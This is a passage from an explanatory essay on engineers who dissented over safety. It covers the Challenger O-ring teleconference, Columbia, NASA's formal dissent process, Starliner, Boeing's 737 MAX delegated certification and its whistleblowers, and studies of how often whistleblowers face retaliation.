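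These suits also proceed slowly and in secret, which is a greater weakness, at least where patients are at risk. Thakur's information did reach the FDA, which restricted imports of Ranbaxy's drugs in 2008, five years before the settlement. But Franklin's suit stayed sealed for three years while the Justice Department decided whether to join, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, and sales of Neurontin for unapproved uses kept growing until at least 2001. The Department of Veterans Affairs bought $287,000 worth of the drug in 1994 and $43.2 million worth in 2002, six years after Franklin told the government what Parke-Davis was doing.

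## NASA and Morton Thiokol: Challenger, Columbia and the dissent procedure that followed

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets for the US space agency NASA, told NASA that the next morning would be too cold to launch the shuttle Challenger. Their own managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. NASA now has a written procedure for taking an engineer's disagreement as far as the head of the agency, but it adopted one only after losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

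### Why cold mattered

Workers assembled each booster from segments. At every joint, two rubber O-rings, a quarter of an inch thick and 37 feet around, kept hot gas from escaping. At ignition the pressure bent the metal and opened the joint slightly within six-tenths of a second, and the rings had to spring out to fill the gap. Cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to spring out. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's expert on the seals, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* concluded that the seals in one joint of the right booster had failed.

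Boisjoly had suspected for a year that cold impaired the O-ring seals. In January 1985 he inspected boosters from the coldest launch so far, when the O-rings had been at about 53 °F (12 °C). Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it jet black. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, by the finance professor Russell Boisjoly with Curtis and Mellican, describes the bench tests that followed. At 75 °F (24 °C) a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F (10 °C) for ten minutes. In July Roger Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the company risked "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol put five full-time engineers on the problem, out of 2,500 people working on the shuttle.

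### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for the night before Challenger's launch was a low of 18 °F (−8 °C). Thiokol's engineers calculated that the O-rings would be at 27 to 29 °F by launch time, more than 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. At 8:45 that evening, Eastern time, they presented their case by telephone to NASA managers at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised the boosters. Lund recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53 °F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, backed him.

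George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, argued that the data were inconclusive because hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 °F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Several people remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words. He said his point was that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

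Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the Utah group kept the line muted for about half an hour. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalled that Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, began by saying softly that they had to make a management decision. Another engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for the managers until he saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, also without success. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four executives voted to launch without asking the engineers to vote.

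Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Mason cited tests in which O-rings still sealed after technicians had cut large pieces out of them. But Thiokol had commercial reasons to agree. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) reports that Thiokol's $800 million contract was up for renewal in 1986 and included a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. The commission concluded that the managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Kilminster, now 91, partly disputes this. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster* (2026), he acknowledged NASA's pressure but did not want to say it had changed his mind.

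When the call resumed, Kilminster read the new recommendation, and a Marshall manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke up. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager who had opposed the launch, now calls this silence his biggest regret. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had felt too intimidated to challenge a decision once his superiors had made it. Boisjoly wrote his disagreement in his notebook but did not voice it on the call. Both men had objected forcefully within the company, but NASA took their silence on the call as agreement.

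Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the call. Late that night they telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to tell him that heavy seas had forced the booster recovery ships back towards shore, so they would be about 40 miles from where the boosters would fall, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought the seals were a matter for his own level of management and that Thiokol had settled it. After the accident, which killed seven people, Aldrich, the launch director and two other top officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said, with hindsight, that he would have stopped the launch.

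### The burden of proof and the charts

Before a flight, NASA normally made contractors prove that their equipment was ready. Lund testified that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", a reversal he noticed only days later.

Reversing the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose engineers can say only that the chance of disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5. If someone must prove that the flight is safe, it stays on the ground, because nobody can rule out 1 in 5. If someone must prove that it is dangerous, it goes ahead, because nobody can rule out 1 in 1,000. Mulloy's complaint that the data were inconclusive was a reason to wait under NASA's usual practice, but it became a reason to launch once the burden was reversed.

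The engineers had less than an hour to prepare their 14 charts, some handwritten, and the charts included evidence against their own case. One showed that four test motors had fired with O-rings at 47 to 52 °F without leaking gas. Another listed small-scale tests at 30 °F that produced no leak, although Boisjoly objected that the solid metal test ring could not bend as a real joint did. The proposed limit of 53 °F was also odd, because it was the temperature of the flight with the worst leak. It was the lowest temperature in Thiokol's flight experience, and nobody had shown that the danger began there.

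McDonald later said he could see why NASA objected to 53 °F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40 °F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40 °F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55 °F. McDonald thought that absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in a few hours however cold the air was. The engineers in Utah had based their argument on flight experience, which made it easier to dismiss as a new rule than an argument based on an existing limit would have been.

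They also concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which made the 75 °F flight look like a strong counterexample. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63 °F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66 °F or above | 20 | 3 |

If damage had struck seven of the 24 flights at random, regardless of temperature, the chance of it striking all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300 (35 ÷ 10,626). This figure somewhat overstates the case, because anyone calculating it now already knows which comparison to choose. Even so, the pattern across all the flights is far more persuasive than the two flights in dispute.

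Edward Tufte, a specialist in statistical graphics, argued in his 1997 book *Visual Explanations* that a good graph of damage against temperature could have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that the engineers did not have the data for such a graph that night, and that Tufte's version confused air temperature with O-ring temperature. Both arguments are plausible, but neither excuses NASA, because even a poor chart can show that nobody knows whether a seal will work at 29 °F.

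### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

The commission first heard of the dispute when McDonald interrupted a closed hearing. Mulloy had just testified that everyone had concluded the temperatures were not a problem. McDonald said that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53 °F. Boisjoly then gave the commissioners his memos and contradicted Mason's account of the evening.

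Thiokol removed Boisjoly from its accident investigation and kept him away from NASA and the seal redesign, although his title was seal coordinator. One executive scolded him for "airing the company's dirty laundry". The company also demoted McDonald. In May Rogers told Thiokol's managers that they should be promoting such people, and members of Congress threatened to keep the company from ever winning another NASA contract if it punished the engineers. Thiokol gave way and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, and the new version never failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012) states that McDonald's career was destroyed, which is hard to reconcile with that promotion.

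Boisjoly also got his old assignment back, at least on paper, but some colleagues thought his testimony had hurt the company. Congress could threaten Thiokol's contracts on behalf of both men, but Boisjoly's workplace was still unbearable, and he went on extended sick leave in July 1986. He then spent 17 years as a forensic engineer and lecturer on ethics. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Prize for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility.

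### Normalization of deviance, or misconduct?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation from the commission's. She coined "normalization of deviance" for a process in which a group finds that something is not working as designed, studies it, carries on without disaster and gradually comes to treat the fault as normal. Hot gas first eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. By 1985 the booster project no longer classed such erosion as an anomaly. After a worse case that summer, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which should have grounded the shuttle until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

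Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that their mistake grew out of a way of judging risk that they shared with the engineers. Boisjoly testified that one bench test had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". Thiokol's certificate of flight readiness, which Kilminster signed on 9 January, did not mention the O-rings.

Before Vaughan's book appeared, Russell Boisjoly and colleagues objected to explanations that blame a system and spare the people in it. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme manager, but according to the commission it had not done so. Russell Boisjoly's group asked why anyone should blame the procedures when an identifiable official had failed to follow them. Roger Boisjoly went further and came to believe that some NASA officials should face manslaughter charges.

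Vaughan's theory works best for the years before 1986, when engineers and managers kept approving flights despite recurring damage, without expecting a disaster. It explains less about the evening before the launch, because Thiokol's managers did not reach that decision gradually. They recommended against launching, heard NASA complain and reversed themselves within the hour. There is no good evidence that any of them expected the crew to die, so the most convincing charge is that they gave in to pressure, not that they knowingly risked lives. Vaughan's view had more influence on the Columbia inquiry. According to a NASA (2006) history, its report gave social causes as much weight as technical ones, partly at her urging.

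### Columbia and the email that Rodney Rocha did not send

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer who helped lead the team assessing the strike, wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. On 21 January he emailed a manager in the engineering directorate to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance".

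Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, and other staff had also asked the military for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the requests cancelled after she could not find anyone who would state a formal requirement for them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, noted that the engineers now had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as Thiokol's had in 1986, but they needed the pictures to do so.

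On 22 January Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". In it he cited the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died. The board judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage within the first week.

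After Challenger, NASA had set up an anonymous reporting system and changed its launch reviews so that contractors' objections would reach top managers. Hale said in 2026 that the culture had changed and that safety had come to matter much more than schedule. But Rocha needed a way to challenge a manager's refusal without seeming disloyal. His dispute was not about a launch, and he did not want to be anonymous.

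### Technical authorities and formal dissent

Before Columbia, a programme manager who was responsible for cost and schedule could also decide almost alone whether a technical risk was acceptable. The investigation board recommended an independent technical authority. NASA now has three, which SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions* (2024) lists as the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. They have staff inside each programme who do not answer to its manager. In 2003 NASA also created the Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists run their own tests and analyses. An engineer in Rocha's position could ask them to help gather evidence.

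NASA's project-management rules also tell staff what to do when they disagree with a decision. They can accept it, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent, which works as follows:

1. The dissenter and the manager write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and what each recommends.
2. They take the dispute to the next level of management, which decides and records its reasons.
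3. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal, level by level, up to the NASA administrator.

A form cannot remove an engineer's fear of harming their career, but it makes going over a manager's head an official part of the job. The second option, to disagree but support the decision, lets staff record a doubt without having to fight over it. However, someone who ought to go further may choose this option because it is more comfortable.

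### The launch of STS-121

In June 2006 NASA's leaders met to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. Engineers had not yet redesigned the ice frost ramps, the foam covering brackets on the fuel tank, and feared that a piece might break off. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, recorded a recommendation of "no-go". The administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to launch.

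Griffin did not dispute that the foam could wreck the shuttle, but he argued that it was unlikely to kill the crew, who could inspect the heat shield in orbit and shelter on the International Space Station if they found damage. A long delay would also leave less time for the remaining flights needed to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor maintained their objections but accepted the decision because the crew could shelter on the station. Their dissent was strategic because they disagreed with Griffin about whether to risk the vehicle.

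Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely. A flight with a 1-in-50 chance of disaster will usually succeed, so the safe landing doesn't prove Griffin right. But the procedure gave dissenters what Thiokol's engineers had lacked in 1986, a decision-maker who knew who disagreed and why, and who took responsibility for overruling them.

### Starliner and the evidence since 2024

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on a test flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the crew briefly lost full control. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, said managers had "heard enough voices that the decision was not clear" (quoted in Cowing, 2024, *Boeing And NASA Simply Cannot Get Their Act Together On Starliner*).

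NASA's technical authorities and its Engineering and Safety Center took part in the Starliner analysis, and the agency scheduled a final review at which anyone could present a formal dissent (NASA, 2024). On 24 August all the NASA representatives at the review agreed to bring Starliner back without a crew, so nobody needed to dissent. Earlier that month an outside safety adviser had called the debate "healthy" (SpaceNews, 2024). *Whither Starliner?* (The Space Review, 2024) reports that Steve Stich, the programme's manager, denied there had been yelling.

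NASA's 312-page investigation report, released in February 2026 and based on 66 interviews, gave a much worse account. Roulette (2026) reported for Reuters that one person did remember yelling and another said there had been no "clear path for conflict resolution". According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the report describes managers who presented data so optimistically that some staff felt lobbied, which discouraged dissent. One interviewee compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

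Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said the most troubling failures were in decision-making and leadership. He was criticising his predecessors, and had twice flown to space with Boeing's rival, SpaceX. But investigators finished the report the month before he took office, so he cannot have shaped its findings. The interviews are anonymous and do not show how many NASA staff felt silenced.

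NASA's final decision, to return Starliner without its crew, was still cautious and went against the contractor. On the way down, a thruster on the crew capsule failed, leaving one working backup. Had that failed too, anyone aboard would have died. The decision to launch was weaker, because NASA accepted the risk of thruster trouble even though thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights. NASA was both Starliner's customer and the judge of its safety, whereas an airliner needs approval from an outside regulator even under delegated certification. NASA (2026) acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

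Russell has been telling the Challenger story to managers at NASA centres since April 2025. He told Michigan Public that these managers face the same pressure to launch as his own managers did, and that nobody wants to be the one who says "I'm not ready".

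## Boeing engineers and delegated certification

Before a new Boeing airliner can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design meets its safety rules. Boeing's own employees do much of the checking under delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a company's staff approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the regulator's behalf. More than 1,000 people at Boeing have this role. They can dissent by withholding an approval, which Thiokol's engineers could not do. But Boeing pays them, and during the development of the 737 MAX, the FAA never learned of doubts that some of them had about the aircraft. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people.

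### Working for the regulator on the company's payroll

Congress first allowed this kind of delegation in the 1920s, and Boeing has held its present form of authorisation since 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 report that Congress ordered after the crashes, sets out the rules. An employee performing a delegated task is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The company must protect delegated staff from interference and give them enough authority to do the work.

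Delegation is practical because the people who know a wing best are usually the ones who work on it, and the FAA would need far more specialists to check everything itself. But suppose a delegated engineer finds that a bundle of wires runs too close to a fuel line and refuses to approve the design. Moving the wires will take two weeks and delay a delivery. She refuses on the FAA's behalf, but a supervisor who has to meet the delivery date may influence her next pay rise, or whether she keeps her job if the company lays people off. Delegated authority raises *p*, the chance that her objection changes the decision, but does not reduce *C*, the burden she can expect from objecting.

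### MCAS and the two crashes

To compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing built the MAX by fitting larger engines to a design the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines' size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Two sensors on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one.

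*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that two Boeing executives approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who granted it did not know about the redesign. The investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

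On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

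### What the delegated employees did not tell the FAA

Some of Boeing's delegated employees had noticed the weaknesses that caused the crashes. In December 2015 one of them asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". In 2016 a delegated employee raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the employee did not take them to the FAA.

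In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees with delegated certification authority knew about the test, and House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, an employee with the same authority agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes of a meeting about the plan included a warning that calling MCAS new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

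The investigators acknowledged that not all of this broke FAA rules, and that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. A delegated employee could therefore have stayed silent because procedure did not require a report, or because reporting would have annoyed the people who set his pay. The 2015 email was only a question, though it looks prophetic in hindsight. But the employee who raised concerns in 2016 went further and made an objection, which reached Boeing but not the FAA, the regulator he was supposed to represent.

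Taking a concern to the FAA might not have resolved it. In a draft 2020 survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

### Curtis Ewbank and the rejected airspeed system

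Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, studied past accidents to make new cockpits safer. Around 2014 he and several more experienced colleagues proposed adding a system called synthetic airspeed to the MAX. An aircraft normally measures its speed through the air with small pressure tubes, which ice or a bird can block. Synthetic airspeed calculates the same figure from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and other data. If the two figures disagree, the flight computer rejects the suspect data, so automatic systems cannot act on it. Boeing already used a version on its 787.

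Managers rejected the proposal twice because of its cost and because it might require more pilot training. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, then rejected it for the same reasons, according to the complaint described in *Boeing whistleblower* (Gates, Miletich and Kamb, 2019). Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator sessions to fly the MAX. Rick Ludtke, who worked on the proposal, recalled his manager saying that Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required the sessions.

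Ewbank resigned in 2015 and later told a Senate committee that he had left in protest. He said a manager had argued against his changes by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." He returned in November 2018, just after the first crash, to work on another aircraft. In April 2019, seven weeks after the second crash, he filed an internal ethics complaint. In it, he also alleged that a manager had decided not to tell European regulators about five incidents he had found in Boeing's records. He had waited until after the crashes because he feared retaliation, according to Fox Business' *Boeing cut 737 Max safety system to save money*. He wrote that colleagues had privately told him they were afraid for their jobs too.

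Before the crashes, Ewbank's dissent was mostly about how much Boeing should spend to reduce the risk from bad airspeed data, which everyone knew could contribute to accidents. Nobody at the time had identified MCAS as a danger, so he had not predicted these crashes. He wrote that no one could be certain synthetic airspeed would have prevented them, though Ludtke thought there was "a very good chance". Ray Craig, a former chief pilot on the MAX, respected Ewbank but remembered synthetic airspeed as less ready than its supporters believed. He said Boeing had always dealt with anything it thought was a safety issue. Boeing could also have protected the aircraft more simply by having MCAS compare the two angle-of-attack sensors.

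Boeing declined to discuss the complaint but said it had rigorous processes for considering such reports and protecting the people who made them. The company passed the complaint to the Justice Department, according to CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019), which relied on *New York Times* reporting. Boeing put Ewbank on leave after newspapers published the details. A spokesman called him "an employee in good standing" in June 2020, according to Gates's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*. The complaint came too late to affect the MAX's original design, but by then regulators and Boeing were discussing whether to add synthetic airspeed or a similar system.

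### A warning from the factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that assembled the MAX. In June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, to warn that exhausted employees were skipping established procedures to keep to schedule. He recommended stopping the line. Campbell replied that quality came before schedule, but it took Pierson five weeks to get a meeting. When Pierson said at the meeting that the military would halt in such conditions, Campbell answered that the military was "not a profit-making organization", according to Pierson's testimony. Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson took early retirement that August.

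After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and spoke to a company lawyer. On 19 February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board, and none replied. The second crash followed less than three weeks later. Muilenburg told Congress that October that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns and added quality checks, but had not changed the production rate in response. House investigators found no evidence that the problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash. This weakens his case as evidence that listening to dissenters would have saved the passengers, but it is still good evidence that a senior manager could take a warning to the chief executive and the board without getting the production line stopped.

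### Two surveys about pressure

Two of Boeing's own surveys show that Ewbank and Pierson were not alone in feeling pressure.

| | November 2016 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | More than 520 delegated employees | About 2,100 manufacturing staff and their managers |
| Wording | Whether they had perceived "undue pressure" | "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards" |
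| Result | 39% had; 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it | 47% answered favourably |

The earlier survey took place while Boeing was certifying the MAX, and a whistleblower gave it to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. If all 520 respondents answered the question, about 200 had felt undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. Muilenburg pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report such pressure, but employees who know the procedure may still be afraid to use it. "Undue pressure" could also mean anything from a manager's impatient email to a threat.

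The later figure comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Some of the 53% may have given a neutral answer, so they did not necessarily all say that their teams had lowered their standards. Boeing nevertheless concluded that schedule pressure was "still significant", and gave the results to the FAA with its safety plan. At the time the FAA was limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, below the 52 a month that Boeing had reached in 2018. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they cannot show whether pressure rose or fell between 2016 and 2024.

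### The 2024 expert panel

The expert panel that Congress ordered provides better evidence on what changed after the crashes. It worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and included specialists from NASA and the FAA. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

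By then Boeing had moved the administration of delegated work away from its design engineers and business units and appointed an ombudsperson to advise delegated staff. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not ended them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". An engineer's company supervisor still took part in the annual audit of her delegated work and had authority over her pay. Some engineers officially had a new supervisor but still reported to the old one. Others said that after they raised concerns, managers had treated them differently or given them assignments they had not asked for.

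Boeing had also set up an online reporting system, Speak Up, in 2019. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. But managers who controlled pay, promotions and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports, including reports about their own chain of command, and the panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report. When employees did tell their managers about a problem, Boeing did not consistently record it in its safety system, and people who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

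The FAA sometimes made matters worse. Interviewees said FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated employees and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. FAA staff also sometimes asked delegated employees for information outside their formal duties, which put those employees in the awkward position of informing on their employer.

Interviews like these cannot measure how often retaliation occurred. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its reforms protected delegated staff, but Boeing provided none. Boeing said publicly that it had taken important steps towards a culture in which employees could speak up, that there was more work to do, and that it would study the findings.

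### John Barnett and Sam Salehpour

John Barnett, a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that assembles the 787, said that workers had left sharp metal shavings near flight-control wiring, that faulty parts had gone missing and might have ended up in aircraft, and that some emergency oxygen systems did not work. Boeing denied that it had compromised safety. An FAA review in 2017 confirmed that the factory had lost track of dozens of faulty parts.

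Barnett retired that year and filed a retaliation complaint under the aviation whistleblower statute, alleging that managers had harassed him and damaged his career. He died in March 2024, before he had finished giving evidence in the case. Police concluded that he had killed himself. Boeing said it was saddened by his death and had reviewed and addressed the issues he had raised years earlier. His family sued the company in 2025, blaming its treatment of him for his death, and Boeing settled that year.

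Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told the Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that workers had not properly filled tiny gaps where sections of the 787's fuselage meet, and that the joints might therefore wear out early. He said that managers had told him to keep quiet, excluded him from meetings and moved him to the 777, where he found other problems. Boeing called his claims about the 787 inaccurate. It said it had tested the airframe for more than three times its intended life without finding fatigue, and that it prohibited retaliation. Boeing already knew about the gaps and had stopped most 787 deliveries for more than a year from 2021 while it dealt with them. Salehpour and the company disagreed about a factual question, how dangerous the remaining gaps were.

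### What the engineers' union could do

Many of Boeing's engineers belong to the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA). A union can gather complaints that members would be afraid to make alone, and the expert panel used SPEEA's surveys in its review. The union can also represent members in disputes with the company, but it has no power to stop an aircraft from leaving the factory and cannot easily find out how Boeing has investigated a complaint.

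In 2024 SPEEA took up the case of two delegated engineers who had insisted two years earlier that Boeing redo some of its safety analysis for the 777 and 787. The union said that the FAA had supported them and Boeing had eventually done the work, but that Boeing then retaliated by giving both engineers poor performance reviews. Boeing replied that it had investigated and found no retaliation. When Boeing refused to give SPEEA the investigation report, the union filed a charge with the federal labour board.

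Boeing's machinists in Washington state could also use a confidential reporting programme, agreed between their union, Boeing and the FAA, under which employees are not punished for what they report. The panel recommended setting up such programmes at every Boeing site.

### Evidence of change since 2025

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule, although the colleague had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. This happened while the expert panel was working, more than four years after the second crash. The delegated employee had at least reached an independent judgement, as the system requires.

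Later that month the FAA let Boeing's delegated staff resume issuing some of the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft, saying it was confident enough in the company's production. Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors had issued all of them for the MAX since 2019 and for the 787 since 2022.

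## What dissent cost the people who dissented

Curtis Ewbank, the Boeing engineer, delayed his ethics complaint because he feared retaliation. Estimates of the share of employees who face retaliation after reporting a problem range from about one in seven to more than four in five, mostly because researchers asked very different groups of people.

### Why the retaliation rates differ

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied frauds in large American companies and found 27 that an employee had exposed. Ten of these employees stayed anonymous. Of the 17 who were named, 14 (82%) lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Some may have lost their jobs first and gone public in revenge, as the employee also sued for wrongful dismissal in 29% of the named cases. By contrast, none of the journalists who exposed frauds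 in the same sample was demoted within a year, and 18% were promoted, against 10% of comparable colleagues.

The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe found in a 1999 study of 394 whistleblowers that employers had fired 69% of those who reported only internally, or forced them to resign or retire. The figure was 84% for those who went outside the organisation. These figures may overstate the risk, because Rothschild told Joshi (2005), in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, that she had found her sample through a support service whose free telephone number had appeared in a magazine, and people who call such a service are often in trouble already.

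The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) started from the whole federal workforce instead. About 42,000 employees answered its survey in 2010:

- 11.1% had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year.
- 65% of those had told somebody.
- 42.5% of those who reported it said that others had identified them as the source.
- 36.2% of the people identified had experienced what they took to be a reprisal or a threat of one.

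If nobody who stayed anonymous suffered a reprisal, multiplying the last two figures shows that about 15% of everyone who reported something did. Multiplying all four gives about 1% of the workforce. Most of these reports were also milder than a warning about a rocket or a drug. The most common complaint was waste in a badly managed programme, and under 5% of those who saw wrongdoing said the most serious wrongdoing they saw was a danger to public health or safety. A 2011 survey of American workers, cited by CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, found that 22% of people who reported wrongdoing faced retaliation.

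A single workplace could produce rates as far apart as these. Suppose 100 employees of a large lift company each report a problem in one year. Supervisors fix the problem in 80 cases, but the company still punishes four of the employees who reported one. Of the 20 whose problems aren't fixed, 15 complain to senior managers, who punish six of them. The other five go to the safety regulator, and the company punishes four of them. In all, 14 people are punished, including five who are fired. Ten of the 14 ring a helpline for whistleblowers, as do two employees who weren't punished.

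| Whom the researcher asks | Number asked | Number punished | Retaliation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who reported a problem | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Those who still work at the company | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| Those who went to the regulator | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Callers to the helpline | 12 | 10 | 83% |

All four rates are correct. An engineer about to mention a hot brake to her supervisor faces a risk nearer the top of the table. If the supervisor has already dismissed her warning and she is thinking of calling the regulator, she should expect a higher risk. Even then, 80% would overstate how much the call itself adds to that risk, because a company that ignores a warning may already be hostile to the person who gave it.

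Rothschild's internal and external whistleblowers came from the same support line, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much going outside the organization matters. Their rates of job loss differed by only 15 percentage points. Even the internal whistleblowers were far more likely to lose their jobs than federal employees were to report any reprisal. This suggests that much of the gap between the studies comes from how researchers found people, and less from whether those people went outside.

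### Jobs, pay and legal bills

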